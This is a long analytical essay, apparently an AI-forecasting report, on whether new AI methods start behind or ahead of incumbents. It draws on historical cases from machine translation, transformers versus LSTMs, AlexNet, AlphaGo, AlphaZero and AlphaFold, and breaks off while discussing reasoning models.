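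AI Impacts' unit is a poor guide to how much a leap in AI would matter. It measures a leap in years of past progress, so the same improvement counts for more in a slow-moving field than in a fast one. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, an algorithm that needed a thousandth of the compute would be only three years ahead of the trend. That is short of the ten-year minimum for a moderate discontinuity, but the algorithm could let many more organisations train the most powerful systems. So it is only mildly reassuring that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, also fell below that minimum.

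Sood and Tellis's counts apply better to AI, because their lower and upper attacks closely match entering below or above the frontier. The counts are a reason to start near even odds that a new paradigm would begin ahead, rather than assume it would begin behind. But their technologies were mostly physical products with one obvious measure of performance. People want LLMs to do hundreds of things, and a challenger would find it harder to be better at all of them at launch.

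Reliability could be a threshold for AI, as range was for the aeroplane. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time finishes about 37 per cent of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time finishes about 90 per cent. A challenger might become much quicker or more inventive than LLMs but still make too many mistakes to do long tasks unsupervised. Once its error rate fell far enough, that progress would become visible all at once.

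However, aeroplanes were useful before they could cross the Atlantic. Alcock and Brown crossed it in a modified bomber. An unreliable AI system could likewise earn money on short tasks, and people could tell from those sales how capable it was becoming. They would be most surprised if its developers kept it to themselves until it could do long tasks.

Forecasters in the 1950s also knew how wide the Atlantic was, whereas nobody knows how reliable or how quick to learn a new kind of AI would have to be before it could take over most of what LLMs do. Similarly, physicists can explain why splitting atoms releases so much more energy than burning chemicals, but there is no comparable theory of how much better a learning algorithm could be than today's methods.

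## Did neural translation and the transformer start behind?

Nobody can derive a new algorithm's advantage in advance, but researchers have measured how some past algorithms compared with the ones they replaced, including two well-documented cases in language. Neural translation, which used recurrent neural networks, started behind the statistical systems that dominated machine translation but overtook them between 2014 and 2016. From 2017, the transformer overtook recurrent networks. It started slightly ahead of them, and its first results gave little idea of how large its lead would become.

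### From phrases to neural networks

In 2014 the incumbent was phrase-based translation. A phrase-based system learns which short phrases correspond in texts and their translations, then combines translated phrases into a likely sentence. A neural system instead uses one network trained to translate whole sentences. Researchers mostly compared the two with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words a machine's output shares with a human translation. They used test sentences from WMT, an annual translation contest.

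Neural networks were first used to improve the incumbent, phrase-based translation. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) used one only to rescore a phrase-based system's suggestions, which raised the system's English-to-French score from 33.3 to 34.5. Later that year, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used a neural network to translate by itself. The best single LSTM scored 30.6, and five LSTMs together scored 34.8.

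That was the first time a purely neural system had clearly beaten a phrase-based one on a large task, but the phrase-based system was a weak baseline, built with the standard Moses toolkit on its default settings. The best system in that year's contest, also phrase-based, scored 37.0, about two points above the five LSTMs and more than six above the single LSTM.

The early neural systems also had easy improvements still to be made, as Christiano expects of a neglected method. Sutskever and colleagues gained almost five points just by reversing the word order of the source sentences, and they described their network as relatively unoptimised. Two years later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) presented a much larger LSTM translator that beat the phrase-based scores in both usual test languages.

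| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| Early single neural networks | 30.6 | 16.5 to 16.9 |
| Google's single network, 2016 | 39.0 | 24.6 |
| Eight of Google's networks combined, 2016 | 41.2 | 26.3 |

Neural systems also overtook phrase-based ones in translation contests over the same period. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) reports that they were ahead at WMT 2016. The lead could still be small. In the paper's German-to-English comparison, a neural system based on the University of Edinburgh's entry and a phrase-based system based on Johns Hopkins University's both scored 34.5. However, Koehn and Knowles ran the neural system in its simplest mode, keeping only one candidate translation at a time.

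A lead of two BLEU points is hard to interpret, so Google also asked bilingual people to rate translations from 0 to 6. On the English-to-French contest sentences, the phrase-based system averaged 3.87, Google's combined networks 4.46 and human translators 4.82. The networks had closed about 62 per cent of the gap between the phrase-based system and human translators. Google then compared a single network with the phrase-based system behind its public service, and the network closed between 58 and 87 per cent of the gap in six language directions. This second test used simple sentences from Wikipedia and news sites, shown without their context, so the ratings probably overstate the quality of all the machine translations.

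So neural translation was behind when researchers first demonstrated it and well ahead when Google adopted it. Part of the delay may have come from running costs. Google's network was too slow to serve the public cheaply until its engineers switched to low-precision arithmetic and the company's own chips. Those chips translated about 6,000 test sentences in 384 seconds, compared with 3,028 seconds on a graphics processor. Neural translation could keep improving while the engineers worked on such problems, as the challenger does in the two-line model when its developers can't release it. Researchers could see the scores rise from paper to paper, but someone who only used Google's service would not have noticed the gains until the company switched.

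### Behind with little text, ahead with much

The result also depended on how much translated text the systems learned from. Koehn and Knowles trained both kinds of system to translate English into Spanish, using anything from about a thousandth of their text to all of it.

| Words of training text | Neural | Phrase-based | Neural lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | −14.8 |
| 24.1 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | +1.0 |
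| 385.7 million | 31.1 | 28.4 | +2.7 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words. Below that, it improved much faster with more text. Between the first two rows, each doubling of the text added about 4 points to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based one. Between the last two rows, each doubling added only 1.35 points to the neural score and 0.9 to the phrase-based one.

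A researcher with only half a million words would have concluded that neural translation was hopeless, because with the smallest sample its output was fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the English. Koehn and Knowles mostly kept to the toolkits' default settings, so a neural system tuned for small samples might have done less badly. The incumbent phrase-based system could also use ordinary Spanish text, which the neural system in this test couldn't. When Koehn and Knowles gave it a further two billion words of such text, its score rose to 30.4, only 0.7 points below the neural system's.

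Even with plenty of training text, neural systems didn't always do better. The phrase-based system was ahead on sentences longer than about 60 word-pieces. Unfamiliar subjects were a bigger problem. A neural system trained on medical documents scored 3.9 on legal ones, against 10.2 for its phrase-based rival. Another, trained on translations of the Koran, rendered the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." The phrase-based system's mistakes were easier to spot, because it left unknown German words untranslated. In 2016, a company had good reason to switch if it translated news from a major language, but to wait if it worked with a rare language or varied documents.

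### The transformer's debut

The LSTMs in Google's translator read a sentence one word at a time and carry a summary forward. Each step has to wait for the one before, which wastes chips that can do many calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this step-by-step recurrence. Its transformer compares every word with every other word directly, so it can process all the words of a training sentence together. Information from the first word can also reach the last without passing through a long chain of steps that may lose it.

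They reported these scores, with estimates of the training compute:

| System | English to German | Operations | English to French | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 network | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Best earlier single network | 26.0 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Best earlier combination of networks | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
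| Large transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The large transformer translated into both German and French better than any previously published system. The small one was also ahead in German but behind in French, where it had used far less compute than competing systems.

The transformer had a bigger lead in compute efficiency. In German, the small transformer beat the best combination of networks using a twenty-third of the compute. In French, the large one did so using about a fiftieth. But combining networks takes a lot of compute to gain a point, so these ratios exaggerate the advantage of the design itself. The transformer outscored the best single network using a fifth or a sixth of the compute. Christiano's estimates from the same paper were larger, which suggests that the answer depends heavily on which systems one compares.

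AI Impacts measures a jump in performance by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. From the phrase-based systems of 2014 to the best combination of networks in 2017, BLEU scores rose by about 1.9 points a year for German and 1.4 for French. The large transformer added 2.0 points for German and 0.5 for French. That equals about thirteen months of progress in German and four months in French, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity.

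Progress in translation didn't speed up much afterwards either. A year later, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) trained the large transformer on 16 machines at once and scored 29.3 in German and 43.2 in French, gains of 0.9 and 1.4 points. That was no faster than the earlier trend. By the field's standard test, both years looked fairly ordinary. Yudkowsky had allowed that a decisive technology might barely raise scores on existing tests.

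The old design also stayed in use for a while. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a set of tests for comparing computer systems, included Google's LSTM translator alongside the transformer. Its designers acknowledged that the LSTM was less accurate, but chose it to represent the many applications that still ran on recurrent networks.

### Where the old network kept up

Translation may have been a poor test of the transformer's strengths. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of 1,024 tokens. Near the start of a passage, the LSTMs predicted as well as transformers with the same number of weights. Further in, the LSTMs predicted worse, and the larger ones they tested didn't close the gap.

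This fits the difference in design. An LSTM has to compress everything it has read into a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look back at the text itself. The news sentences in the WMT tests average about 30 words, so nearly all the sentences a translator handles one at a time are short enough for an LSTM to keep up. The transformer's advantage would have been much easier to see on a task that required reading several pages, but few people were using networks for that in 2017.

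Kaplan and colleagues compared networks of equal size, so their results don't show how much extra compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure that extra compute as part of their attempt to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

### Many small changes

They began with ablations, which are small-scale tests of single innovations. The innovations tested this way accounted for little of that gain. They took a transformer with only 3.6 million weights, replaced one part at a time with an alternative, retrained it, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same error.

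Each change saved less than half the compute. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where and how the network rescales the signals between its layers. Replacing the older SGD with AdamW, a better rule for adjusting the weights, saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes the output of each unit, saved 1.17. Changing the schedule for the size of the weight adjustments made less than 5 per cent difference.

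The efficiency gains also overlapped. Four of the changes separate an early transformer from a modern one, and multiplying their individual effects predicts a gain of 3.55 times. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the early one. They compare the individual ablations to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than a real Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the test exaggerates the modern engine's importance.

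### One change that grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a dozen or more sizes each. For each family, they tuned the learning rate and fitted a scaling law, using the same floor E for all three.

| Family | A | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

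The LSTM has the better starting height (a lower A) but the worse slope (a lower α). The two transformers have almost the same slope, and replacing SGD with AdamW didn't change the slope much either.

If an early transformer trains with C operations, setting the two errors equal gives the compute that an LSTM would need to match it:

LSTM compute = (39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067)

The exponent on C is about 1.33. Whenever the transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's has to grow about twenty-one-fold to keep up. Using the rounded values in the table, the formula gives:

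| Transformer's compute | LSTM compute for the same error | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^13 | 1.4 times |
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 times |
| 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 times |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 times |

Both designs are the same in every row. At 10^13 operations the two are nearly level, and a researcher could reasonably prefer the LSTM for its longer track record. At 10^22, an LSTM would need more than a thousand times the compute to match the transformer. The experiments covered runs of roughly 10^16 to 10^17 operations, so the first row and the last two are extrapolations.

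Gundlach and colleagues use this effect to reconstruct the history of efficiency. For the training runs of 2023, at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. The switch to the transformer contributes a factor of 352. This is lower than the figure in the last row of the table because they assume that developers were still dividing their compute badly between model size and data. Correcting that division contributes another factor of 3.7, and this gain also grows with scale. Everything else they count contributes a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total. For a run of only 10^16 operations, they think the gain over the whole period might be just 20 times.

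The exact figures are uncertain. If the difference in slope were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves fixed at their measured values for 10^16 operations, the total could range from 485 to 35,860 times. Forethought also disputes the constant factor of two for mixture-of-experts designs, citing later estimates of 7 and 20 times in large runs, which would mean that this factor also depends on scale.

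The LSTMs in this comparison also had only one layer at every size, while the transformers gained layers as they grew. Two layers gave worse results than one at every size tested. But Sutskever and colleagues, whose network had 384 million weights, found that each additional layer helped considerably, and Google used eight in each half of its translator. A large LSTM with many layers might not have fallen so far behind. The direction of the result is more certain than the size of the gap, because Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs lost ground to transformers in a separate experiment with longer texts.

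### If the transformer had arrived later

The transformer's initial lead was modest partly because it arrived in 2017, when the largest training runs were small by today's standards. It improved faster with compute than LSTMs did, so its lead grew as companies bought more compute. A successor to LLMs would arrive when that compute already exists. We can estimate how much this matters by supposing that nobody had invented the transformer and companies had kept scaling LSTMs.

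If the LSTM's developers increased their compute fivefold a year, they would need 2.7 years to make up the transformer's 77-fold advantage, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate it for the training runs of 2017. For the runs of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold and would take 3.6 years to make up. At 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimate for Grok 4, the formula gives an advantage of about 45,000-fold, or 6.7 years. Extending a fit from tiny networks that far is reckless, but it illustrates how the same invention produces a bigger jump the later it arrives.

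Immature engineering wouldn't necessarily hide the jump. The faulty division between model size and data would have reduced a late transformer's 1,300-fold jump by a factor of less than four. Forethought similarly argues that even a terrible version of a transformer first built in 2026 would obviously beat the LSTM, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000. A worse risk is that a new method fails to train at large scale until somebody finds the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with SGD beyond a certain batch size, the number of examples it processes before each adjustment.

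Somebody also has to run the method at a large enough scale to see the lead. Vaswani and colleagues trained their large model for three and a half days on eight graphics processors. In that time, eight data-centre chips doing 10^15 operations a second each would perform 2.4 × 10^21 operations, about a hundred times as many as the 2017 run used. By the formula, an equally modest first experiment would now show an advantage four or five times larger than it did in 2017. This makes a big lead harder to overlook, and Forethought concludes that abundant compute makes scale-dependent methods easier to discover. More compute would therefore make the jump from a late discovery larger, but it also makes a very late discovery less likely.

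The imaginary history also probably overstates how many chips companies would have bought for LSTMs. Companies bought so many chips partly because transformers kept improving with more compute. LSTMs improved less with scale and had to be trained step by step, so an industry that still relied on them would probably have spent less. The hardware overhang would then have been smaller when the transformer arrived. The same limit on spending can't be assumed for a successor to LLMs, since companies have already bought the chips.

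Not every successor would have a steeper slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which design changes barely affected the slope, and one on speech in which transformers improved faster than LSTMs. In their own scaling experiments, only the switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the slope much. If a challenger started out less efficient than today's models and had the same slope, it would stay less efficient however much compute was available.

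## Did deep learning start ahead in image recognition, board games and protein folding?

The transformer's first translation scores were only a point or two above those of the networks it replaced. Deep learning made much more sudden gains in other fields. In 2012 a neural network won the main image-recognition contest by about ten percentage points. In 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player, and in 2020 the company's AlphaFold predicted protein structures far better than any rival.

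These systems all outperformed the best existing methods when they first appeared, so they count against the view that new methods usually start behind. But specialists knew of weaker forerunners in every case, and some of the leads were much smaller than their reputation suggests.

### Ten points on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed each year to write programs that sorted photographs from it into 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The results in the table come from the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), except for the 2015 figure, which comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

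| Year | Entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner, AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner, neural network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner, neural network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner, neural network | 3.57% |

The incumbents relied on features that experts designed by hand, such as summaries of the edges and textures in each part of a picture. A fairly simple program then learned to match those summaries to labels. AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million adjustable weights, learned its features directly from the pixels. A version trained on extra pictures reduced the error to 15.3 per cent.

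AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless finds no discontinuity of ten years or more. The winning error had fallen by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet cut it by a further 9.4 points in one year, so

(25.8 − 16.4) / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years

of extra progress. A fall from 50 to 49 per cent is easier than a fall from 2 to 1, so AI Impacts also measured progress by the logarithm of the error and by its reciprocal. Those gave jumps of about four and six years.

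This is weak evidence of smooth progress, because the contest was only two years old, so the earlier rate comes from a single interval. The best hand-designed entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011, which suggests that the incumbents were slowing down. If they had really been improving by 0.8 points a year, the same calculation would give almost eleven years. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend entirely ambiguous.

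Progress also sped up after 2012. The winning error rate shrank by a factor of about 1.09 between 2010 and 2011, and by an average factor of 1.66 a year between 2012 and 2015. By the 2013 contest, the vast majority of entrants used deep convolutional networks, and nine teams beat AlexNet's 16.4 per cent error.

### The networks before AlexNet

Computer vision researchers had reason to expect something like AlexNet. In February 2012, eight months before AlexNet's contest results, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported records on several sets of small images. Its convolutional networks made half as many mistakes as people on German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, a less prominent test than ImageNet with photographs only 32 pixels wide, they cut the best error from 18.5 to 11.2 per cent. That 39 per cent reduction was similar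 to AlexNet's 36 per cent reduction of the best ImageNet error.

Both teams trained on graphics cards made for video games. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that good code ran 50 to 100 times faster on these cards than on an ordinary processor. One of their networks, for Chinese characters, would have taken more than a year to train on an ordinary processor. They trained their traffic-sign networks on four cards for 37 hours, or 148 card-hours. AlexNet was trained on two cards for five to six days, or about 264 card-hours.

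Few vision researchers took neural networks seriously. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall this in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their AlexNet paper with a new prologue. They say a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They also say that multilayer networks had disappointed people since the 1980s because they needed far more labelled data and computation than anyone had.

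AlexNet is therefore a small example of a hardware overhang. The graphics cards were already on sale, the core learning algorithm was decades old, and ImageNet had recently supplied the labelled pictures. Three people at a university could combine them without a large budget, which is close to the situation Byrnes imagines for a brain-like AI. Training took at most about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, the total if the cards had run at top speed throughout. Krizhevsky and colleagues also expected better results just from waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets, and the contests of the next three years proved them right.

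### Go: a decade early?

Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out thousands of partly random continuations from the current position and favours the moves that lead to wins most often. By 2014 these programs played as well as strong amateurs but were still far below top professionals. AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search, one that proposed promising moves and one that estimated who was winning.

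Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo won 99.8 per cent of its games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. They said people had thought such a result was at least a decade away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

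Elo ratings, which describe a player's strength by a single number, help to express the size of this lead. If a player scores a share s of the available points against an opponent,

rating lead = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 99.8 per cent implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, while a score of 76 per cent implies a lead of about 200.

By 2014, neural networks had spent two decades behind the best Go programs. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) lists neural Go players from as early as 1994. A program from 1996 reached only about 13 kyu on a full board, the level of a casual player. A small network from 2008 predicted experts' moves 34.6 per cent of the time, as well as any other method at the time, but couldn't play at any reasonable level.

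In December 2014, two groups found that bigger networks did much better at Go. Clark and Storkey's network, described in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), predicted 44.4 per cent of expert moves and consistently beat GNU Go, a traditional program. A network built by Maddison and colleagues predicted 55 per cent, compared with 35 and 39 per cent for two of the strongest programs of the time. Their narrow three-layer network won 3.4 per cent of its games against GNU Go, while one with twelve layers won 97.2 per cent.

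Even the larger network couldn't beat the best searching programs. It won 47 per cent of its games against the Go program Pachi when Pachi simulated 10,000 continuations per move, but only 11 per cent when Pachi simulated 100,000. The network was already ahead at predicting expert moves but still behind at winning games. When Maddison and colleagues added a search of 100,000 continuations to their network, the combination beat the network alone in 87 per cent of games. Several of them went on to build AlphaGo. Most of its important parts were public ten months before it played Fan Hui.

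Facebook had a similar program, Darkforest. Two researchers, Tian and Zhu, did most of the work on it from May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go*, a 2017 paper that reuses the program. On a popular Go server, the network alone held a rank of 3 dan, and the full program, with search, held 5 dan. These are solid amateur ranks, well below a professional's. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015), one version of the network without search won 18 of 29 games against players ranked 3 dan.

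Darkforest weakens Yudkowsky's claim that no comparable team was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. A second large company was combining the same kinds of network and search, but with far fewer people and no equivalent of AlphaGo's network for judging positions. Someone who knew only about Darkforest would have expected neural networks to move gradually to the top of computer Go.

### How much of AlphaGo was hardware?

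DeepMind also gave AlphaGo far more computing power than earlier programs had used. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* warns that its record mixes very different machines. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan Hui. A trend line through such results can't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from bigger computers.

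DeepMind's own ratings make a rough separation possible, because the company tested AlphaGo on several sizes of machine.

| Program | Graphics processors | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program in the test | none | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, spread over many machines | 176 | 3,140 |

The largest version of AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by about 1,210 Elo points. With a single graphics processor, its lead was about 250 points, enough to win roughly four games in five. By this measure, extra hardware during play accounted for nearly four-fifths of the largest version's lead.

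In one respect, that overstates the importance of hardware. AlphaGo's parallel searches had to wait for the single graphics processor, and a version designed for that machine would probably have played better. Crazy Stone's developers also couldn't have got the same improvement by buying graphics processors, because their program had no large network to run on them. AlphaGo's improvement depended both on a method that could use the extra chips and on DeepMind's ability to pay for them.

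So a new algorithm can be moderately ahead on one machine and far ahead on the machines that a rich company owns. People outside DeepMind saw the combined effect of the algorithm and the hardware. Christiano explains AlphaZero's large lead in Go by saying that few people had invested in the game before a big laboratory took it over. That explanation fits AlphaGo just as well.

Other groups followed quickly once DeepMind had published the method. By early 2017, Tencent's Fine Art and the Japanese program DeepZenGo had both beaten leading professionals. These programs had caught up with the 2015 version of AlphaGo, but DeepMind's current version was stronger.

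### Chess: a smaller lead over a better-tuned incumbent

In chess, deep learning competed with conventional programs that people had improved for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress and coincided with both a switch to faster test computers and the arrival of a stronger program. The ratings come from games on standard hardware and don't include AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

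The best chess program in 2017 was Stockfish, which volunteers develop in public. It combined a very fast search with hand-written rules for judging positions. By mid-2018, supporters had donated more than 1,000 years of processor time to test possible changes, most of them tiny.

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in a 100-game match, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish.

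Stockfish's developers and other chess programmers objected to the conditions:

- Both programs had exactly one minute per move, although Stockfish could normally decide to spend longer on difficult positions.
- Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, which was little for a machine running 64 parallel searches.
- It had no library of opening moves, and the version DeepMind used was about a year old.
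- AlphaZero ran on four of Google's own AI chips, which Stockfish couldn't use, so nobody could say whether the hardware was equal.

DeepMind answered most of these objections in 2018 with a 1,000-game match. Stockfish now had 32 gigabytes of memory and a normal tournament clock. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. The formula gives AlphaZero a lead of 100 rating points in the original match and about 52 in the fairer one. Stockfish was gaining roughly 50 points with each major release, so a 52-point lead equaled about a year of ordinary progress.

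AlphaZero's training speed, discussed earlier with Greenblatt's estimates, was more remarkable than its lead. This last stage of progress in neural-network chess was fast partly because DeepMind used more than 5,000 specialised chips. Earlier neural networks had played much less well. In 2015 Matthew Lai's Giraffe, which learned to evaluate positions on its own, reached about the level of an International Master, well below the best human players and much further below Stockfish. Lai later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero.

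### How Stockfish absorbed the idea

DeepMind described AlphaZero in enough detail for volunteers to build an imitation, Leela Chess Zero. In May 2019, about seventeen months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of the main computer chess championship. The two programs then traded the title for a while.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to their program instead of switching to AlphaZero's design. The network was of a type called NNUE, which Yu Nasu had invented for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only a few pieces, so the program can update most of the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. The network therefore runs fast enough on an ordinary processor for Stockfish to keep its very fast search.

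The developers trained the first such network on Stockfish's evaluations of millions of positions. They reported that the new version, Stockfish 12, would typically win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. Stockfish then beat Leela in the next championship final and took a lasting lead. In 2024 its developers removed the hand-written rules for judging positions.

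Chess players who used Stockfish never had to switch to a separate challenger, although the continuity argument assumes that users do. Their program improved faster for a year as it changed from a pure search program to a hybrid. An incumbent can absorb a newcomer's advantage in this way when that advantage lies in one replaceable part, such as how the program judges positions. LLM companies might similarly absorb a new kind of memory, but it is harder to see how they would absorb a different learning algorithm for the whole network.

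### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years since 1994, a blind contest called CASP has tested their methods on structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on.

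The best team's median score on the hardest targets, proteins with no known relative to use as a template, had stayed between roughly 30 and 40 for a decade. In 2018 DeepMind entered for the first time and raised it to nearly 60. Its system, AlphaFold, predicted 24 of the 43 hardest targets with high accuracy, and the next-best group predicted 14.

That was a large lead over a field that was already improving fast. Parts of a protein chain that touch tend to change together as the protein evolves, so researchers can often predict which parts touch. The best predictions of these contacts were correct about 27 per cent of the time in 2014, 47 per cent in 2016 and 70 per cent in 2018. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago had used deep networks to predict contacts before DeepMind entered. In 2018 both groups predicted distances between amino acids instead of contacts. Within about a year, an academic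 group led by David Baker had published a method that did better than the 2018 AlphaFold on the same targets.

DeepMind redesigned its system for the 2020 contest. The new version, AlphaFold 2, used the transformer's attention mechanism and learned to predict atomic positions directly. Its median score was 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest targets. Its median error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. The contest's organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins.

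AlphaFold 2, in 2020, is the best example in this section of a new design starting far above the frontier, even though its predecessor already led the field. DeepMind trained it for a few weeks on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which it compared to using 100 to 200 graphics processors. That was modest for a large AI company but far more than most academic groups in the field had. Baker's group came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy in July 2021, after hearing DeepMind outline the method, and by 2022 most leading entrants were building on AlphaFold 2.

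### Where the large leads appeared

| System | Entry point | Weaker forerunners | Training compute | Time until rivals caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4% error against 26.2% | Convolutional networks on small images | 2 gaming cards, 5 to 6 days | 1 year |
| AlphaGo, 2015 | About 1,210 rating points ahead, or 250 with one graphics processor | Move predictors of 2014, Darkforest | 50 graphics processors, about a month | 1 to 1½ years |
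| AlphaZero in chess, 2017 | 50 to 100 rating points ahead | Giraffe | More than 5,000 AI chips, 9 hours | About 1½ years |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Backbone error of 1 ångström against 2.8 | AlphaFold of 2018, contact predictors | 128 chip cores, a few weeks | About 8 months to come close |

The largest leads appeared where a well-funded group applied deep learning to a problem that had received little compute. Go and protein folding are the clearest examples. In chess, DeepMind used a similar method and far more chips, but its lead was small because its opponent, Stockfish, had been carefully tested for years. AlexNet also took on a problem that had received little compute, but its group had little money and needed only two gaming cards in 2012.

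The contrast with chess may be less sharp than it appears from the ratings, because strong chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps rating gaps small even when one program is much better. Four famous cases also can't establish a rule, because people remember them for their leads and have forgotten most of the networks that entered a contest and lost.

If the pattern holds, a successor to LLMs should gain less on tasks where companies have already spent heavily, such as programming, and more on problems they have neglected. But the incumbents in all four fields depended on hand-coded knowledge, and deep learning replaced much of it with learning from data. LLMs already learn nearly everything from data, so a successor would need some other advantage, and we can't tell from these cases how large it would be.

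## Did reasoning models jump ahead of the trend?

The most recent large change of method in AI happened inside the incumbent paradigm, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Researchers had measured LLMs on dozens of tests by then, so we can estimate how far above the earlier trend the new models started.

### What OpenAI changed

An ordinary LLM starts its answer immediately. People had known since 2022 that it does better on hard problems if they tell it to "think step by step", which makes it write out a chain of thought first. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to make its models better at using a chain of thought.

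In mathematics and coding, a program can check each attempt, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. In an October talk, three OpenAI researchers described how o1 had learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors.

The gains varied by task. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a newsletter report on the release, human judges preferred o1-preview to OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. OpenAI also held back its best version, the full o1. It ranked in the 89th percentile in programming contests, while o1-preview ranked in the 62nd, so OpenAI was further ahead in September than its customers could see.

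### The step on Epoch's index

Most AI tests stop being informative within one to three years because the best models come close to full marks. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many tests into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

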